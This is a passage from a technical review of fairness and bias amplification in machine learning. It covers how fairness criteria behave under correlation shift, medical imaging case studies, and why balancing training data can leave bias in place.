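But DPA gives one number for each direction, so it cannot show which combination is responsible. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes can cancel, which is the problem absolute values were meant to solve. For example, a model might strengthen the link between women and cooking but weaken the one between men and gardening. They also warn that DPA treats unequal counts as bias. If a firm hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, the hiring rates are equal and Wang and Russakovsky's metric shows no bias, but DPA does. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older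 metric for such cases.

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, adapted the approach to image captions. Captions can link a group to words that nobody has annotated as attributes. To show this, the researchers selected human-written captions in which each object appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs did not. With beds, for instance, men were more often lying and women more often sitting. Metrics based on annotated objects stayed at 0.50, the value for no bias, however uneven the verbs were. The researchers' own measure of bias in the captions rose from 0.64 with a 30-to-20 split in the verbs to 0.89 with a 45-to-5 split.

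The difficulty with signs also arises in work on language models. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measures how strongly a model's continuation of a text depends on the group the text mentions. For each group, it compares the probability of a continuation that expresses a stereotyped attribute with the probability of one that expresses the alternative. A signed score cancels out when the same group has opposite effects for different attributes, so the paper averages the mutual information between group and attribute, which is zero if the group makes no difference and positive otherwise. Like Multi_MALS, this avoids cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. It also doesn't compare the model with its training data, so it measures the strength of the bias rather than how much of it the model added.

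Some recent work still considers a single attribute. The metric in *BRIDGE the Gap* relates being an English-language learner to one label, a high score. With one label and many essays, cancellation and noise from rare combinations are unlikely, but the metric cannot detect a bias that appears only when two attributes occur together.

*BiasConnect* (2025) measures how attributes affect each other in text-to-image models. It changes one attribute in a prompt, such as the person's ethnicity, and generates images from the original and changed prompts. Another model then answers multiple-choice questions about each image, such as whether the person is male or female. The method uses these answers to calculate whether more variety in one attribute brings more or less variety in another.

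*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports two results of this method. In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a widely used image generator, informal clothes made librarians look happier. The score was 0.31, which indicates that varying the clothes would also vary the emotions. For athletes, the score between ethnicity and gender was −0.40 because the generated South Asian athletes were mostly men, so making the athletes more ethnically diverse would leave fewer women among them.

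## What happens to fairness when the correlations change

### Fixed error rates, changing weights

The joint distribution of an input X, a label Y and an auxiliary factor Z can be written as a product of three terms:

$$P(X,Y,Z)=P(Y)\,P(Z\mid Y)\,P(X\mid Y,Z)$$

In a correlation shift only the middle term changes, so pictures of, say, men at stoves look the same as before.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use this to split a model's average error into parts. Let $R_{zy}$ be the average error on examples with factor z and label y. A finished model makes the same errors on these examples before and after the shift, because the examples look the same. The error on the new data is therefore

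$$R_{\text{new}}=\sum_y P(y)\sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z\mid y)\,R_{zy}$$

and the shift changes only how much each combination counts. The damage happens earlier, during training, when errors in rare combinations hardly affect the average. When the correlation weakens, those combinations become common, and their high error rates start to count.

In Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results, images in which both cues are uncommon make up 0.25% of the training distribution and account for about 7.5% of the errors on it. If all four combinations of common and uncommon cues were equally frequent, these images would account for about 69% of the errors. A test set of 2,000 images with the training correlations would contain about five such images, too few to measure their error rate.

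A model can also pass a fairness test because its errors happen to balance. Suppose half of 1,000 pictures show cooking, 90% of the cooks are women, and 90% of the other people are men. A model is right on 98% of the pictures in each of the two common combinations (women cooking and men not cooking) and on 60% in each of the two rare ones. Its accuracy is 94.2% for both women and men. Now suppose half of the cooks are men and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls to 91.7% for women and 84.4% for men.

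Checking for equalized odds would have shown from the start that this model was unfair, because the model recognizes 98% of the women who are cooking but only 60% of the men who are.

### Which fairness criteria survive

Equalized odds compares P(Ŷ | Y, Z) between groups. If the prediction depends only on X, and P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed, these rates cannot change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves this for changes in prevalence, the share $\pi_z$ of positive labels in group z. The result also covers correlation shift, because by Bayes' rule a change in P(Z | Y) changes P(Y | Z).

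Other criteria do depend on prevalence. With TPR for the share of true positives that a model finds and FPR for the share of true negatives that it wrongly marks positive, the rate of positive predictions in a group is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid z)=\pi_z\,\text{TPR}_z+(1-\pi_z)\,\text{FPR}_z$$

and the share of positive predictions that are correct is

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,z)=\frac{\pi_z\,\text{TPR}_z}{\pi_z\,\text{TPR}_z+(1-\pi_z)\,\text{FPR}_z}$$

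Suppose a medical model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, and 30% of each group is ill. It gives a positive result to 31% of each group, and 77% of those results are correct. If prevalence in one group rises to 50%, that group's figures become 45% and 89%. The model now violates demographic parity, and it also violates *predictive parity*, which requires a positive prediction to be equally reliable in every group. Its error rates have not changed at all. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than guessing can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if

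$$(\pi_1'-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)=(\pi_0'-\pi_0)(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0)$$

where a prime marks the new prevalence. This would normally be a coincidence.

In their synthetic experiment, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to over 0.2. Because they built the data to keep P(X | Y, Z) fixed, the experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real populations. They also adjusted the decision thresholds to restore demographic parity in the new data. In one test, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. It isn't obvious that this is an improvement, because if a disease becomes more common in one group, a good model should find more cases there.

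*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a similar invariance for models that output a set of possible labels. When the threshold is fixed and only the mixture of groups changes, the share of sets that contain the true label stays the same within each group. The paper did not test changes within groups.

Changes within groups are where a second auxiliary factor V matters. Someone who tests equalized odds by gender averages over V:

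$$P(\hat Y=1\mid y,z)=\sum_v P(v\mid y,z)\,P(\hat Y=1\mid y,z,v)$$

Suppose a model recognizes 95% of the people cooking in kitchens and 60% of those cooking outdoors, whatever their gender. In the training data, 90% of the cooks of each gender are in kitchens, so the model recognizes 91.5% of the men and 91.5% of the women. In the new data, half of the men cook outdoors, so the share for men falls to 77.5% while the share for women stays at 91.5%. This 14-point gap appears even though the model never used gender and each kind of picture looks the same as before. An auditor who recorded only gender would think P(X | Y, Z) had changed. The guarantee for equalized odds therefore holds only if the test includes every factor whose correlations change, or if the model doesn't rely on the ones left out.

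### Sex as a shortcut in chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Each study was labeled as pneumonia or no abnormal finding. They left out enough healthy women to create a training set in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then made six test sets in which this share ranged from 10% to 95%.

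A standard network did best of all the methods at the training correlation, but its performance dropped quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. A network trained on data weighted to remove the correlation, and penalized for encoding sex, did worse at the training correlation but better on the test sets whose correlations differed most from it. Using the penalty without the weighting, which pushes towards demographic parity, overcorrected.

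The usual claim that fairness reduces accuracy holds only if models are judged solely on data like the training set. The most accurate model on such data generally violates equalized odds, because the patient's sex really is evidence of disease there. But Makar and D'Amour prove that the best model among those whose error stays the same at every correlation satisfies equalized odds. The proof assumes that the disease leaves signs in the image that do not depend on the patient's sex, which is plausible for pneumonia but not for every condition.

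### Roh and colleagues' correction

Roh and colleagues study models that an algorithm has already trained to be fair. They measure the bias in a dataset by the correlation coefficient

$$\rho=\frac{P(Y{=}1,Z{=}1)P(Y{=}0,Z{=}0)-P(Y{=}1,Z{=}0)P(Y{=}0,Z{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)P(Y{=}0)P(Z{=}1)P(Z{=}0)}}$$

When the overall shares of labels and groups stay fixed, ρ is proportional to

$$c=P(Y=1\mid Z=1)-P(Y=1\mid Z=0)$$

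which is the gap between the groups' true rates. In the earlier example of forty pictures, 60% of the women and 40% of the men were cooking, so c and ρ are both 0.2.

This gap limits how accurate a model can be under demographic parity. Each group's predicted rate has to move away from its true rate until the two meet, and every step is a mistake. With two groups of equal size the error rate is at least c/2. This is 10% for the forty pictures, and it would be 40% if c were 0.8. Equalized odds imposes no such limit in theory, since a perfect model always satisfies it, but in Roh and colleagues' experiments a higher correlation made the trade-off with accuracy worse there too. They also prove that if a model keeps its gaps in both criteria within ε, then

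$$|c|\cdot|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|\le 2\varepsilon$$

The second factor is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose output doesn't depend on its input. When the correlation is high, a model can come close to meeting both criteria only by becoming less informative.

The levelling model from the earlier example missed two of the twelve women who were cooking and wrongly predicted cooking for two of the twelve men who were not. Suppose the correlation then changes, so that half of each group is cooking. With the same error rates, the model predicts cooking for 42% of the women and 58% of the men. A perfect model would now satisfy demographic parity without any correction, so the correction causes the gap.

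Roh and colleagues therefore change the training data before the fairness algorithm runs. They take a sample of labels and groups from the place where the model will be used and estimate c. They then look for new shares w′ of the four combinations of label and group that have this c and stay as close as possible to the original shares w, by minimizing

$$\sum_{y,z}(w_{yz}-w'_{yz})^2$$

The overall shares of labels and groups may move by a small amount, 0.1 in the experiments. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the method uses a convex approximation and draws a new training set with the resulting shares. For the forty pictures, halving c to 0.1 would change the counts from 12, 8, 8 and 12 to 11, 9, 9 and 11.

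The experiments used logistic regression and three fairness algorithms, on 2,000 synthetic examples and on the COMPAS data. In the test data, c was half its value in the training data. Unfairness in the table is the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| Data and fairness algorithm | Algorithm alone | After removing the whole correlation | After matching the new correlation |
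|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, penalty for unfairness | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic, adversarial training | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Synthetic, adjusted batches | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, penalty for unfairness | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, adversarial training | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, adjusted batches | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

Matching the new correlation gave the lowest unfairness in every row, though the first two differences on COMPAS are no larger than the variation between runs. Removing the whole correlation made unfairness worse each time, because the test data still contained half of it. The benefit of matching grew with the size of the shift. When the synthetic test data had only 10% of the training correlation, the correction reduced unfairness with the adjusted batches from 0.108 to 0.003.

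In these tests, Roh and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact new value of c. In another test, they entered wrong values when the true value was 60% of the training value. Accuracy improved for every value they entered, but fairness improved only for values above 30%. They also trained on American income data from the 1990s and tested on data from the 2010s, where the inputs had changed as well. They estimated c at 0.140 from a sample of 1,000 people, close to the true value of 0.147, and adding the correction again worked better than using the fairness algorithms alone.

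The method needs true labels from the new setting. Income surveys supply them quickly, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. The method is also mainly useful for demographic parity, since equalized odds would still hold without it after a pure correlation shift.

### Hospitals where several factors change together

Correlations probably rarely change on their own. In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes in the make-up of the population, the inputs, the prevalence of the label, and the relationships between these. They state that most real shifts are *compound*, meaning several of these change at once.

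In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues examined two such cases. In the first, a network identified skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on American test data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

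To explain the increase, they drew a causal diagram of the data and tested whether location directly affected each part, after adjusting for the other parts that influence it. Every part differed between the two locations. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the American patients. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex. For one condition in women over 65, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. The tests show that no standard guarantee applied, but not how much of the 12.86 points each cause accounts for.

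The second case used intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on data from general units (a dataset of 17,641 patients) and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, so an auditor who checked only its size would have missed a change in which groups the model served badly. The model performed comparatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and comparatively well for that age group in the cardiac units.

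Schrouff and colleagues then corrected the predictions for equalized odds by age, using data from the general units. In those units, the age gap in accuracy fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units it rose to 11.4, and the violation of equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Patients in the two kinds of unit differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatment. They point to the reason for admission, which the model was not given, as a main cause of all these differences.

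The largest study of this question is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The labels to predict were an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, and no abnormality. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the networks missed illness. With standard training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The rates also differed by race, by sex and by the two combined. The gap tended to be larger when a patient's group could be predicted more accurately from a network's internal representation, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82.

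Several debiasing methods closed most of these gaps on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of overall performance, but the result elsewhere was unpredictable. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness in Boston with its fairness on the other collections, for 16 combinations of finding and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 when the finding was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age. It was −0.50 when the finding was a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race combined, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but weak.

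The fairness gap between two groups at a new site equals the gap at the old site plus the difference between the groups' changes in performance. For example, one network trained to recognize healthy X-rays in California wrongly classified ill women and ill men there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

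If the threshold had been fixed, a change in the correlation between disease and sex could not have produced that gap by itself. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so part of the gap may come from the thresholds. But they also found that the images differed between collections, even within most groups. This fits the earlier cooking example, in which an unrecorded second factor changed only for men.

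Someone choosing a model may have data from only one hospital. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and attribute, choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the group gave smaller fairness gaps on the external data, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. A likely reason is that such a network cannot use the group as a shortcut, however the correlation changes.

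Later work has found that some gaps persist across sites while others change. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on X-rays and text, and found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients in five international datasets. It also underdiagnosed Black women. The gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. In *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, a model that detects weak heart function from chest scans had similar strengths and weaknesses across groups at a second hospital.

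More suitable data can help, but only partly. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) generated 565,154 artificial X-rays, pairing each radiology report with every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories. They trained classifiers on these images, then on real ones. This reduced the gap in missed disease by 19.3% on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model of prolonged opioid use after it was transferred to the US veterans' health system. Retraining made the model more accurate there, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and patients with severe other illnesses.

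The factor that changes may not be demographic. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found mostly small gaps by age, sex and race in a model for brain scans. The larger gaps were mainly between makes of scanner, for two types of scan. Siemens machines had produced most of the training data, and the paper attributes these gaps to variation in the data "rather than systematic model failure". The distinction matters little for patients, because if one group mostly attends hospitals with other scanners, that group bears the errors either way.

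Most medical models never undergo such a test. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 used data from an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

### How realistic the benchmarks are

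None of these hospital studies needed the extreme correlations of the standard benchmarks, where a cue typically matches the label in 95% to 99% of the training images. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared such benchmarks with real datasets. They measure the *magnitude* of a bias by how much a particular value a of an auxiliary factor changes the distribution of the label:

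$$\text{magnitude}(a)=\text{KL}\big(P(Y)\,\|\,P(Y\mid Z=a)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of examples for which the magnitude of Z is above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 100% in the benchmarks, 8% in COCO for the link between gender and skateboards, and 15% in COMPAS for the link between race and risk level.

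The difference arises because benchmark designers make every value of the factor informative, as with both kinds of background in UrbanCars. With real attributes, often only one value is informative. Suppose half of the pictures in a collection show a man and half show a woman, 5% contain a skateboard, and 90% of those with a skateboard show a man. A skateboard is strong evidence that the picture shows a man, but its absence is almost no evidence that the picture shows a woman, since 48% of the remaining pictures still show men. Kuang and colleagues prove that both values can be strongly predictive only if the factor and the label are about equally common.

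This matters for methods developed on the benchmarks. One trains a first model to pick up the bias and then gives more weight to the examples this model gets wrong. On heavily biased coloured digits, it raised accuracy on balanced test data from 53.4% to 64.6%. With weak and infrequent bias, it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 69.7%, and with no bias, from 94.1% to 70.2%. Kuang and colleagues explain that when most examples contain no strong cue, the first model learns the real task from them, and the method then gives these useful examples too little weight.

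The prevalence measure probably understates the problem when there are several factors, because it assesses each one separately. With two equally common labels, a cue that matches the label 60% of the time has a magnitude of about 0.02, far below the threshold. But as calculated earlier, six such cues can together outweigh a strong signal if they are independent. A model could therefore learn to make systematic errors from a dataset with a prevalence of zero.

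The benchmarks are still useful for showing that a mechanism exists and for comparing models under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to how large the harm is in practice. In the income data from the 2010s, the gap c between men and women was 0.147, whereas a balanced benchmark with a 95% match has a gap of 0.90.

### When a model may use a correlated attribute

Some correlations carry information that stays valid. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly causes a difference in risk. A model predicting that risk would be worse if it didn't rely on sex at all, and they recommend matching its reliance on sex to the true causal effect.

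An attribute can also change what the evidence means. Makar and D'Amour note that heart conditions look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A model needs age to interpret these recordings and would misread some without it, so using age here is not a shortcut around the evidence.

Using race in the X-ray tasks is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through socioeconomic status, and that this relationship can vary with place and time. They let the people who deploy the model decide whether to use it, but those people need local data to decide, because a correlation in training data from Boston, for example, does not show whether the link holds in Hanoi.

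If only the prevalence differs, a model can keep using the group and update what it infers from it. Asiaee and Aryan give the correction, which in terms of odds is

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'_z/(1-\pi'_z)}{\pi_z/(1-\pi_z)}$$

If the share of a group with a disease rises from 30% to 50%, the estimated risk for a patient in that group rises from, for example, 40% to 61%. This adjustment requires knowing each patient's group and assumes that the disease looks the same as before.

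The corrected risks are accurate for each group, but they can conflict with equalized odds. If a clinic treats everyone above the same risk threshold, more patients in the affected group exceed it after the correction, including some who are healthy, so that group's false-positive rate rises. Yang and colleagues found the same conflict among their networks for recognizing healthy X-rays. Networks with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in the reliability of their probabilities. For a treatment decision that depends on the patient's actual risk, reliable probabilities may matter more than equal error rates.

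## Why balancing the training data can leave the bias in place

If a model learns a correlation from its training data, the obvious remedy is to remove the correlation before training. *Joint balancing* does this by resampling or reweighting the examples until the label Y and the auxiliary factor Z are statistically independent. Schrouff and colleagues write the balanced distribution Q as

$$Q(X,Y,Z)=P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

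The fraction is the weight of each example: the share its combination of label and factor would have if the two were independent, divided by the share it actually has. In the earlier example of forty pictures, pictures of women cooking make up 12/40, or 0.30, but would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if cooking and gender were independent. Each of these pictures therefore has a weight of 0.25/0.30.

| | Pictures | Weight | Weighted count |
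|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 12 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Women not cooking | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Men cooking | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Men not cooking | 12 | 0.83 | 10 |

Dropping pictures from the larger combinations or repeating pictures in the smaller ones serves the same purpose.

Balancing the labels alone does not remove the bias. Suppose a quarter of the pictures in a collection show cooking, all the cooks are women, and a third of the other people are women, so women make up half of the people overall. If a developer repeats cooking pictures until they are half of the collection, the share of women rises to two thirds, and all the cooks are still women.

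Joint balancing can do harm even when Z is the only auxiliary factor, because it trains the model as if the label were equally common in every group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied these weights to 3,000 simulated datasets in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. In the worst case, a minority of 20% had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The formula gives ill people in the minority a weight of 0.79 and other ill people a weight of 1.07. The models' miss rates for ill people became more equal between the groups, but about three quarters of this improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem. The simulated labels were correct. If doctors had under-recorded the disease in one group, the same weights might have partly corrected the error.

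### An early warning from COCO and imSitu

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing prevents bias amplification. Their measure, *leakage*, is the accuracy with which a second network, the "attacker", can guess a person's gender from a list of labels. The attacker never receives the picture. If f is the attacker's guess and $g_i$ the gender of the person in picture i, the leakage of a dataset D is

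$$\lambda_D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[f(Y_i)=g_i\big]$$

Model leakage, λ_M, is the same quantity for an attacker trained on the model's outputs. The attackers' data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

A model that makes random mistakes leaks less than the true labels. For a fair comparison, the researchers randomly changed true labels until their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, matched the model's. They defined amplification as the model's leakage minus that of the altered labels.

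They then removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data to predict the objects or activities but not gender. The table gives the results in per cent, with amplification in percentage points.

| | Leakage, true labels | Leakage, altered labels | Leakage, model | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
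| COCO, original | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but it did not reduce amplification. On COCO, the model's leakage fell by about seven points and the altered labels' leakage fell by roughly the same amount, so balancing there removed bias that the model had been reproducing but not the bias it was adding. On imSitu, the model's leakage fell by only two points.

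The exact size of the amplification is uncertain because the attacker received the model's continuous scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Scores contain more detail about a picture, so some of the difference may not be amplification. This problem applies equally before and after balancing, so it does not explain why balancing failed. The reduction in training data might explain it. Balancing cut the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156 and the imSitu set from 24,301 to 14,684, and Hall and colleagues found that amplification can grow with less training data.

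Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled attributes are a different cause. Their example is children, who may appear in many cooking pictures and more often with women than with men. Suppose a balanced collection has equal numbers of women cooking, men cooking, women not cooking and men not cooking. Children appear with 60% of the women and 40% of the men who are cooking, and with 30% of the women and 10% of the men who are not. A model that predicts cooking whenever it detects a child will predict it for 45% of the women and 25% of the men, although the true share is 50% for both.

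They did not test this example, but another of their experiments supports the general idea. Covering each person with a black box, without balancing the data, reduced amplification from 9.9 to 5.3 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 10.1 on imSitu. About half of the amplification remained with the people hidden, although the shape of a box may still give some hint of who is behind it.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, came closer to a direct test. They used an image generator to paint a synthetic man and a synthetic woman into the same COCO picture, which gives both genders the same surroundings, labelled or not. They trained networks on these pictures and on conventionally balanced ones, and tested them on real photographs. One test hid the people and counted how often a network guessed each gender from the surroundings alone. The results for a ResNet-50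 were:

| Training data | Leakage above that of the true labels | More frequent guess relative to the other | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4 | 6.3 times | 66.4 |
| Balanced by repeating pictures | 9.7 | 3.8 times | 62.6 |
| Balanced by dropping pictures | 12.2 | 2.0 times | 58.3 |
| Painted-in people | 7.5 | 1.1 times | 66.0 |

Ordinary balancing reduced the bias but left much of it in place, and it made the network less accurate. With identical surroundings, the network predicted the two genders almost equally often when the people were hidden. This is good evidence that unlabelled surroundings were an important cause of the bias. The remaining leakage of 7.5 points shows that they were not the only cause, at least by this measure.

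### Four causal graphs

Whether balancing works depends on how the data came about. Schrouff and colleagues describe this with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows lead from causes to their effects. They compare four situations:

- *One factor.* The label determines one part of the picture, such as an animal's shape, and the auxiliary factor determines another, such as the background. An unobserved cause makes label and factor vary together.
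- *Input before label.* The input determines the label, as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful. An unobserved cause again links the label to Z.
- *Two factors.* A second auxiliary factor V also affects the picture and is correlated with both the label and Z.
- *Entanglement.* The label and Z jointly determine a single feature. A bear's fur colour, for example, may depend on both its species and its habitat.

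For three of the graphs, they modified MNIST. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Z was the colour, red or blue, of a band of noise at the top of the image. In the original training data, 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones had red noise. V was whether a green cross appeared on the left or the right. For the second graph, they used Amazon reviews, and Z was an artificial ending added to common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The final test data had none of these correlations.

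| Situation | Training data | Accuracy with training correlations | Accuracy without correlations | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| One factor | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Input before label | Labels balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Input before label | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Two factors | Balanced for Z only | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
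| Entanglement | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

With one factor, balancing removed nearly all of the measured bias. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.380 to 0.836, and the equalized odds gap between the colours fell from 0.539 to 0.018. Before balancing, the researchers could recover the colour from the network's last internal layer with 99.6% accuracy, but afterwards they could no longer recover it.

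When the green cross stopped matching the digit, accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.647, so the network had relied on the cross. But even 0.769 is strangely low. The cross was on one side for 80% of the low digits and on the other for 90% of the high ones, so its position alone should give an accuracy of about 0.85, and the network without a cross reached 0.871. The network with the cross seems to have trained badly, so its worst-group accuracy of 0.555 may overstate the harm from V.

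The zero for entangled data probably comes from high digits with red noise. In training, the noise was blue if the digit was high or Z had its second value, so red noise appeared only with low digits. In the test data, Z alone set the colour, so some high digits had red noise. The network presumably got all of these wrong, because red noise had always indicated a low digit in training. This test is harsher than a correlation shift because it includes a combination that was absent from the training data.

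A simpler example shows that entanglement can keep balancing from removing the bias even without new kinds of images. Suppose Y and Z are independent, each is 1 half of the time, and the model receives only a feature that is 1 when Y or Z is 1. When the feature is 1, Y is 1 in two thirds of cases, and when the feature is 0, Y is always 0. The correct probabilities given this feature therefore average 2/3 in the group with Z = 1 and 1/3 in the group with Z = 0, although Y is 1 for half of each group.

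### The condition for success

Schrouff and colleagues give a sufficient condition for balancing to work. Call the part of the input that bears on the label S, and the rest R. The original data must satisfy

$$R\perp (Y,S)\mid Z\qquad\text{and}\qquad S\perp Z\mid Y$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the bar is treated as known. In the digit example, the rest of the image must give no further information about the digit once the colour of the noise is known, and the digit's shape must give no information about the colour once the label is known.

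If both parts hold, P(s, r | y, z) equals P(s | y)P(r | z). In the balanced data, Bayes' rule then gives

$$Q(y\mid s,r)=\frac{P(y)P(s\mid y)\sum_z P(z)P(r\mid z)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')P(s\mid y')\sum_z P(z)P(r\mid z)}=\frac{P(y)P(s\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y')P(s\mid y')}$$

The sum over z is the same for every label, so it cancels and the best prediction depends only on S. In the original data, the sum contains P(z | y) instead of P(z), so it differs between labels and the colour affects the prediction.

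The green cross violates the first part of the condition because it belongs to R and its position indicates the label even when the colour is known. One position multiplies the odds of a low digit by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the other multiplies those of a high digit by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Balancing label and colour does not change these factors if the cross depends only on the label.

V does not always overturn a prediction. In the earlier example, with a signal of 9 to 1 and two cues of 4 to 1, balancing one cue would leave the signal stronger than the remaining cue. With three such cues, balancing one would leave two with joint odds of 16 to 1, which could still outweigh the signal. Partial balancing can therefore solve the problem or leave most of it in place, depending on the combined strength of the unbalanced cues.

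The reviews violate the second part, and in this case balancing creates a correlation that was not in the data. Suppose half of the reviews in each group are well written. In group 1, readers find 90% of the well-written reviews and 40% of the others helpful. In group 0, the figures are 60% and 10%. After joint balancing, only 42% of the reviews in group 1 are well written, against 58% in group 0. This happens because well-written reviews in group 1 are mostly helpful, and balancing gives helpful reviews in that group less weight. In the Amazon experiment, balancing made the predictions more stable, but accuracy was poor and worst-group accuracy was still below one half.

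The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can still work when it is violated. The condition also concerns the best possible model, which a trained network may not match. It is hard to check for images because S and R are not recorded as separate variables.

### How a penalty can lead to another shortcut

When balancing is not enough, a developer might add a penalty to the training objective. Schrouff and colleagues used one that grows when the model's outputs differ between values of Z among examples with the same label, which pushes the model towards equalized odds. The penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the entangled digits but lowered it to chance level on the digits with a green cross.

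A penalty on colour gives a network no reason to avoid the cross. Suppose a model reads only the cross, and the cross depends only on the label. Among digits with the same label, the model's outputs are the same for red and blue digits, so the penalty is zero. The model is about 85% accurate in training, but it is right half of the time in every group once the cross is random. The measured performance was likewise steady on the balanced training distribution, and accuracy was low on the test data. Schrouff and colleagues infer that the network relied entirely on the cross.

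The penalty doesn't force this outcome, because a model that used only the digit's shape would also avoid the penalty. But the cross is much easier to recognize than the shape. A network that can no longer use colour is likely to rely on the next easy cue, and a stronger penalty on colour will not prevent this.

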